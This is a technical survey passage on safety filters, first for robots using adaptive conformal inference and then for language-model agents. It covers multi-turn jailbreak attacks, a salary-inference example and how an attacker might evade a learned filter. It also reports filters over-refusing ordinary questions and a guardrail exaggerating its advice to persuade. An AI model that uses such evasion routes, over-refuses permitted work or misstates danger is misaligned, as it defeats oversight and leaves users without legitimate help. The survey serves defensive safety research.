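In *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai make the filter stricter when its recent safety estimates have been too optimistic. Before an action u, the filter has a learned value Q̂(z, u). One step later, it has a new latent state z⁺ and can compute the target y from the discounted safety Bellman equation, with l̂(z) as the margin and V̂(z⁺) as the value of the next state. If Q̂ was higher than y, the difference is the score for that step, and otherwise the score is zero. The filter keeps a list of past scores and takes a quantile q from it. It accepts the task controller's next action only if

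Q̂(z, u) ≥ q + λm + (1 − λ) l̂(z),

where m is a small fixed margin. Larger recent errors raise q and make the filter stricter.

The filter also adjusts which quantile it uses. It takes the (1 − δₜ) quantile at step t and then sets

δₜ₊₁ = δₜ + η(δ − eₜ),

where eₜ is 1 if the latest score was above q and 0 otherwise. In their first experiment, δ was 0.2 and the step size η was 0.05. Each miss then lowers δₜ by 0.04, and each step without a miss raises it by 0.01, so δₜ stays level only if one step in five is a miss.

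This rule does not assume exchangeability. If δₜ starts at δ = 0.2, the share of misses after T steps differs from δ by at most (1 − δ + η)/(ηT). This bound is 0.017 after 1,000 steps but 0.17 after 100, so it is loose for short runs.

More importantly, the bound applies to the learned value function, not to the machine's actual safety. The rule compares two outputs of the network, neither of which is the true margin. Huriot and colleagues call the result a soft guarantee and argue that errors in the learned value can be assumed to correlate with changes in true safety.

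The method was tested on a simulated car that had to reach goals among obstacles using only camera images. In runs of 1,000 steps, the learned value fell below its limit on 140 steps per run with a fixed threshold, 36 with the adaptive threshold at δ = 0.2, and 20 at δ = 0.1. These counts rely on the learned value, so they do not show how often the car actually hit something. Both kinds of filter reduced the number of goals reached from about six per run to about one.

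A variable that the latent state z omits cannot affect this method, because the classifier, the value function and the target are all functions of z. As the pan heats up, its colour image may stay the same until the wax melts. If it does, the target also stays the same until then, and the score remains zero.

### Measuring the prediction error directly

Cao and Bansal found that both signals can give no warning even when the error is plainly visible. In their simulation of a car in a slippery zone, the predictions of Seo and colleagues' networks continued to agree until the car crashed. Huriot and colleagues' score stayed at zero for several steps after the car sped up, because the value function and its target came from the same wrong model and so were consistent with each other.

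Their own filter uses the same adaptive rule to turn recent distances between predicted and observed latent states into a radius r. Instead of checking the value at the predicted state ẑ, it searches for the lowest value nearby:

V̄(ẑ) = min over z with |z − ẑ| ≤ r of V̂(z).

If the model has been accurate, r is small and the filter behaves almost like an ordinary one, but if the model has been wrong, the filter has to allow for worse outcomes. A calibrated upper limit on r keeps the search away from latent states that correspond to no physical situation. The filter uses this limit at the start of a run because it has no errors to learn from yet.

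One experiment compared four filters on a real robot arm that had to throw a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. Each filter received 20 recorded failures and 20 recorded successes under each of three conditions, for a total of 480 runs.

- Under normal conditions, all four filters prevented many of the failures.
- When the arm jerked the tomato out of the dustpan, the plain filter and the one with the adaptive threshold prevented few failures. The new filter and the one based on disagreement prevented most of them.
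- When the images reached the world model ten frames late, or about two thirds of a second, the new filter prevented twice as many failures as the next best one.

In one simulated task, the arm had to place a globe on a shelf without toppling a vase. The filter based on disagreement had the fewest failures when the researchers disturbed the world model. But it often stalled the robot because it treated so many situations as unfamiliar. The new filter completed more tasks. Its search increases the time per step from 18 milliseconds to about 40, which is still within the 67 milliseconds available at 15 decisions per second.

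Cao and Bansal prove a loose bound on how often the prediction error exceeds the radius. With their settings for the real arm, the bound allows the error to exceed the radius on up to 45% of steps, plus a term that shrinks over time, and it holds with probability at least 75%. It also assumes exchangeable runs, which the filter's own recovery actions can violate. They describe the method as reactive and without formal safety guarantees.

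The method cannot help with the hidden unstable variables of the previous section, since Mootz and colleagues proved that no calibration after the encoder can. It may also react too late to a variable that becomes visible only at the moment of failure. For example, while the arm tilts a full bottle, every image matches the prediction for an empty one. The prediction error rises only when the first grains fall, and the fallback in that experiment would then stop the arm with the bottle still tilted.

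## Language-model agents: filtering on the conversation history

Researchers have begun to build similar filters for language models, using the conversation transcript as the observation history. The hidden state includes the user's intent and facts outside the conversation, such as a bank balance. The action is the model's next reply or tool call (a command to other software, such as one to send a payment). The disturbance is an adversarial user who chooses messages to cause harm.

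The kernel is the set of conversations that the model can continue in some way that avoids harm, whatever the user writes next and whichever hidden situation consistent with the transcript is the real one. If harm can come only from a harmful reply, the model can always avoid it by refusing, so the kernel contains every conversation with no harmful reply so far.

A model that acts in the world may not be able to stay safe by refusing to act. Suppose a shopping agent must get a cart below $50 before an automatic checkout and has time to remove two items. The items cost $30, $25, $20, $15 and $5, so refusing to act would leave the total at $95. Removing the two most expensive items would bring it down to $40. If the agent removes the $5 item first, it can get the total down only to $60. That step breaks no rule and lowers the total, but it takes the agent out of the kernel.

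### Two harmless questions

Suppose a company's assistant may give the average salary of any group of four or more people but must not reveal any individual's salary. A user asks for the average of a five-person team, which is $50,000, and then for the average of the same team without Dana, which is $45,000. The five salaries total $250,000 and the four without Dana's total $180,000, so Dana earns $70,000.

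Each question is harmless alone, so a filter that checks single messages must either allow both or refuse all questions about averages. With the transcript, a filter can allow whichever question comes first and refuse the other. *One Turn Too Late* looks for the earliest turn at which delivering the reply would make the whole conversation sufficient for harm.

The two averages together reveal Dana's salary whatever the user intends, so this filter does not have to infer intent. It does have to account for what the user has already learned, which may not appear in the transcript. If a colleague has told the user the four-person average, for example, giving the user the five-person average reveals Dana's salary. To rule out such leaks, the filter would have to refuse every request for an average, because the user might have learned the other one elsewhere.

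### Barriers on single tokens

The first barrier filters for language models acted on tokens, the word fragments a model builds text from. In *CBF-LLM*, Miyaoka and Inoue (2024) treated the text so far as the state x and defined the barrier function B as a sentiment classifier's score for "positive" minus the higher of its scores for "neutral" and "negative". Before Llama 3 adds a token, the filter discards candidates that violate the discrete-time barrier condition, B(x⁺) ≥ (1 − α)B(x). If B is 0.5 and α is 0.3, the next value must be at least 0.35. With α = 1, the condition reduces to B(x⁺) ≥ 0, and the filter is a plain blacklist.

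*Stopping LLMs from Going Rogue* proves, for a continuous-time model of a language model, that control over the first token alone is enough to make any function that meets mild assumptions a barrier function. Finding a barrier function may therefore be easier than finding one that identifies harm accurately, and the guarantee is only as good as that accuracy.

In *Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability*, Karnik and Bansal (2025) instead predict the lowest safety margin that the rest of the reply will reach. The exact state would be the model's cache of everything it has processed, which grows with every token, so they use a fixed-length vector from one of the model's layers. When the predicted margin is too low, the filter tries small random changes to this vector and keeps the best one. In tests on five open models, it gave earlier and more accurate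 warnings than previous methods. The prediction assumes that the model always picks the most likely token, but chatbots often choose at random among several likely ones.

*BarrierSteer* (2026) trains neural barriers on a model's internal states. Stronger steering reduced the success rate of fixed attacks to zero on one benchmark, and it often helped against attacks optimized for the defended model. All these filters act within a single reply and do not model what the user might ask next.

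### A barrier over the whole dialogue

*Steering Dialogue Dynamics for Robustness against Multi-turn Jailbreaking Attacks* (Hu, Robey and Liu, 2025) treats each turn as one time step. An embedding model converts every message into a vector. One network updates a latent state after each user message, and another predicts the vector of the reply. The latent state is needed because a reply depends on the whole conversation.

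A third network, the safety predictor, uses the latent state and the user's new message to predict how harmful the reply will be. Its training labels come from GPT-4o, which scored replies from 1 to 5, with 5 counting as harmful. The risk score h is the predicted probability of a 5 minus that of the most likely safe score. The filter blocks the message if h ≥ −m, where m is a margin. The filter therefore restricts the disturbance, which is the user's message, whereas an ordinary safety filter restricts the controller.

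The barrier function is the highest value of h + m over all messages the user could reasonably send next. The theorem states that the dialogue stays safe if, at every turn, this value is negative and would still be negative after the worst possible message. The proof assumes that the learned networks are correct. Nobody can list all reasonable messages, so Hu and colleagues assume during training that the recorded attack messages are the worst ones. In use, the filter checks only the message that has arrived.

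They trained the networks on attacks against GPT-3.5 Turbo that spread a harmful request over several turns. They then tested the filter on other models with the automated attack methods ActorAttack, Crescendo and Opposite-day. The table gives the share of 200 harmful requests for which each attack succeeded, and the share of harmless but sensitive prompts that the system refused.

| | ActorAttack | Crescendo | Opposite-day | Harmless prompts refused |
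|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 60% | 56.5% | 72.5% | 0.4% |
| GPT-4o with filter | 3.5% | 26% | 32.5% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5 | 35.5% | 35% | 32.5% | 5.2% |
| GPT-5 with filter | 4% | 15% | 10.5% | 12.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 54% | 37% | 25% | 3.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with filter | 11% | 30% | 13.5% | 7.4% |

The filter transfers to models it was not trained on, but it reduces usefulness more than the last column suggests. With the margin used for GPT-4o in the table, m = 0.001, the filter lowered the model's score on MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions, from 87% to 63%. A blocked question counted as wrong, so the filter must have blocked at least 24% of the questions.

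A smaller margin lowers the MMLU score less. For Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, m = 0.0004 reduced ActorAttack's success rate from 42.5% to 5.5% and the MMLU score from 66% to 60%. Raising m to 0.001 reduced the attack's success rate only slightly further, to 4%, but lowered the MMLU score to 47%. Hu and colleagues recommend 0.0005. They chose this value from test results, not from a bound on the networks' errors, and the risk scores differ so little that a small error could change the filter's decision. In one of their examples, h was −0.0010 three messages before the harmful reply and 0.0002 for the message that produced it.

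### Learning to recover

In *From Refusal to Recovery*, Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025) learn a safety value and a backup policy together. Their guardrail, ReGuard, is a one-billion-parameter language model that receives the same text as the agent. They train it with the discounted safety Bellman equation. The safety margin measures outcomes in a simulator, such as the distance to an obstacle or the money left in a budget, rather than the wording of a reply.

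The main test is a simulated car that moves at constant speed among obstacles. The guardrail receives a written description of the car's surroundings and chooses between steering left, steering right and going straight. Pandya and colleagues chose this task because they could compute a near-ideal filter from the true state and compare the guardrails with it. The table shows how often the car reached its goal when each guardrail did all the steering.

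| Guardrail | Reached the goal | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the true state | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| Trained on a language model's safety judgments | 44.4% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, no extra training | 39.5% | 59.4% |

ReGuard was less reliable at classifying actions as safe or unsafe. It accepted 99% of the actions after which its own backup policy could keep the car safe, but it also made false-safe errors, accepting 44% of the actions after which the backup policy could not. Pandya and colleagues conclude that the learned value overestimates the backup policy's ability to recover.

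Pandya and colleagues also used ReGuard as a filter for three other language models, and it gave the highest success rate for each. One alternative was a monitor that predicted only whether the next action would cause a collision, and stopped the run if so. It had the fewest failures, but only because the simulation ended before the crash. When they paired this monitor with a backup policy that had reached the goal in 82% of runs on its own, the success rate hardly improved, because the monitor switched to the backup policy too late.

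The other two tests give weaker evidence. In a shopping task with a $50 budget and a limited number of removals, ReGuard succeeded from seven of eight starting carts, as did GPT-4o without extra training. ReGuard's base model, also without extra training, succeeded from five.

In the third test, ReGuard wrote advice to a simulated driver, played by another language model. The driver's success rate rose from 45% to 64%, with ReGuard intervening on 62% of steps. But ReGuard's prompt already contained the correct steering action, so the test measured its ability to persuade the driver rather than to find a safe action. When the driver responded only to urgent advice, ReGuard stressed the danger and put the recommended action in capitals. ReGuard's safety objective does not penalize exaggeration because it depends only on the outcome.

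### Recovery or refusal

Pandya and colleagues argue that refusing to act is not always safe, as when an agent stops steering a fast car. They add that most guardrails detect danger without providing a way to escape it. Their experiment with the late monitor supports training the monitor and the backup policy together, since a warning helps only if the backup policy can still avoid the danger in the time left.

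The argument is weaker for ordinary chatbots. If a chatbot can do harm only through its text, refusal is a backup policy that is known to be safe and needs no training. A learned recovery policy can itself cause harm. Training one also requires a simulator that reports outcomes reliably, which Pandya and colleagues acknowledge is an open challenge for many tasks. Their guardrail also works for only one fixed definition of failure.

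Recovery also fails when an action cannot be undone. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) names irreversible effects as one reason the classical theory of program monitors does not carry over directly to agents that send emails or move money. Text that the user has not yet received is easier to take back, and *RBCBF* does this by rolling a reply back to an earlier token and continuing from there under barrier control.

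Several guardrails from 2026 offer something between refusal and a separate recovery policy:

- *OSGuard* (2026) returns a blocked action to the agent with a short explanation, and the agent proposes another action from the same state. This works if the environment waits, as a text editor does and a moving car does not.
- *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (2026) trains a guardrail to give feedback that helps the agent revise its plan. Each check and revision adds a delay.
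- *DreamGuard* (2026) applies a learned world model to the agent's history and can pass, hold or block an action. It estimates both the immediate danger and the risk that has built up over earlier steps.

*TRACE* (Miah, Anika and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to consider both a harmless and an adversarial explanation of the user's behaviour before each reply. The model then answers fully, answers within limits or declines. Averaged over seven attack methods, attacks succeeded 14.5% of the time, compared with 31.4% for the strongest competing defence and 74.9% with no defence. The model still complied with 93.3% of prompts in tests for unnecessary refusal. Like a belief support, the method keeps both explanations open, but its plausibility scores are learned, so it can dismiss the true one.

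### What carries over from control theory

The guarantees for machines depend on quantities that an engineer can bound or at least estimate. The table lists what replaces these quantities in Hu and colleagues' dialogue barrier and in ReGuard.

| Control theory | Counterpart for language models | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Safety margin | A simulated outcome, or GPT-4o's score for a reply | Exact in the simulator; the judge can be wrong |
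| Dynamics error | Error in the predicted reply vector | An average over training conversations, with no bound on the worst case |
| Disturbance bound | The set of messages a user might send | None; recorded attacks stand in for it |
| Backup known to be safe | Refusal if only text can do harm, otherwise a learned policy | ReGuard's policy failed in 19% of driving runs |
| Fiber defect | Variation in safety among situations with the same latent state | No measurement |

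Pandya and colleagues note that one latent state can correspond to several real situations, all of which would then have to be safe. They treat the latent state as a single estimate to simplify the mathematics. They give no formal guarantee but suggest that engineers could add one afterwards with conformal calibration.

An adaptive user makes such calibration difficult because, unlike a gust of wind, the user can react to the filter by rewording a blocked message and trying again. Suppose engineers calibrate a filter so that a new attack message has a 5% chance of getting through. If a user tries 20 versions and their chances are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is about 64%.

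Engineers can instead treat a whole attack, including all its retries, as one calibration case, just as they can calibrate a state estimate on whole runs. The resulting bound covers new attacks that are exchangeable with the recorded ones, but not a different strategy that a user invents after studying the filter.

Hu and colleagues tested one adaptive attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo with m = 0. At each turn, the attacker generated three candidate messages and sent the one with the highest risk score. The success rate was 43.5%, compared with 43% for the ordinary attack. This test provides little evidence about evasion, because the filter is most likely to block the message with the highest score. An attacker trying to get past the filter would look for messages with low scores that still lead to harmful replies.

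Their test of unfamiliar attacks is more informative. ActorAttack succeeded against Llama 3 in 42.5% of cases without a filter, 4% with a filter whose training data included ActorAttack, and 17.5% with a filter when they left both ActorAttack and Opposite-day out of the training data.
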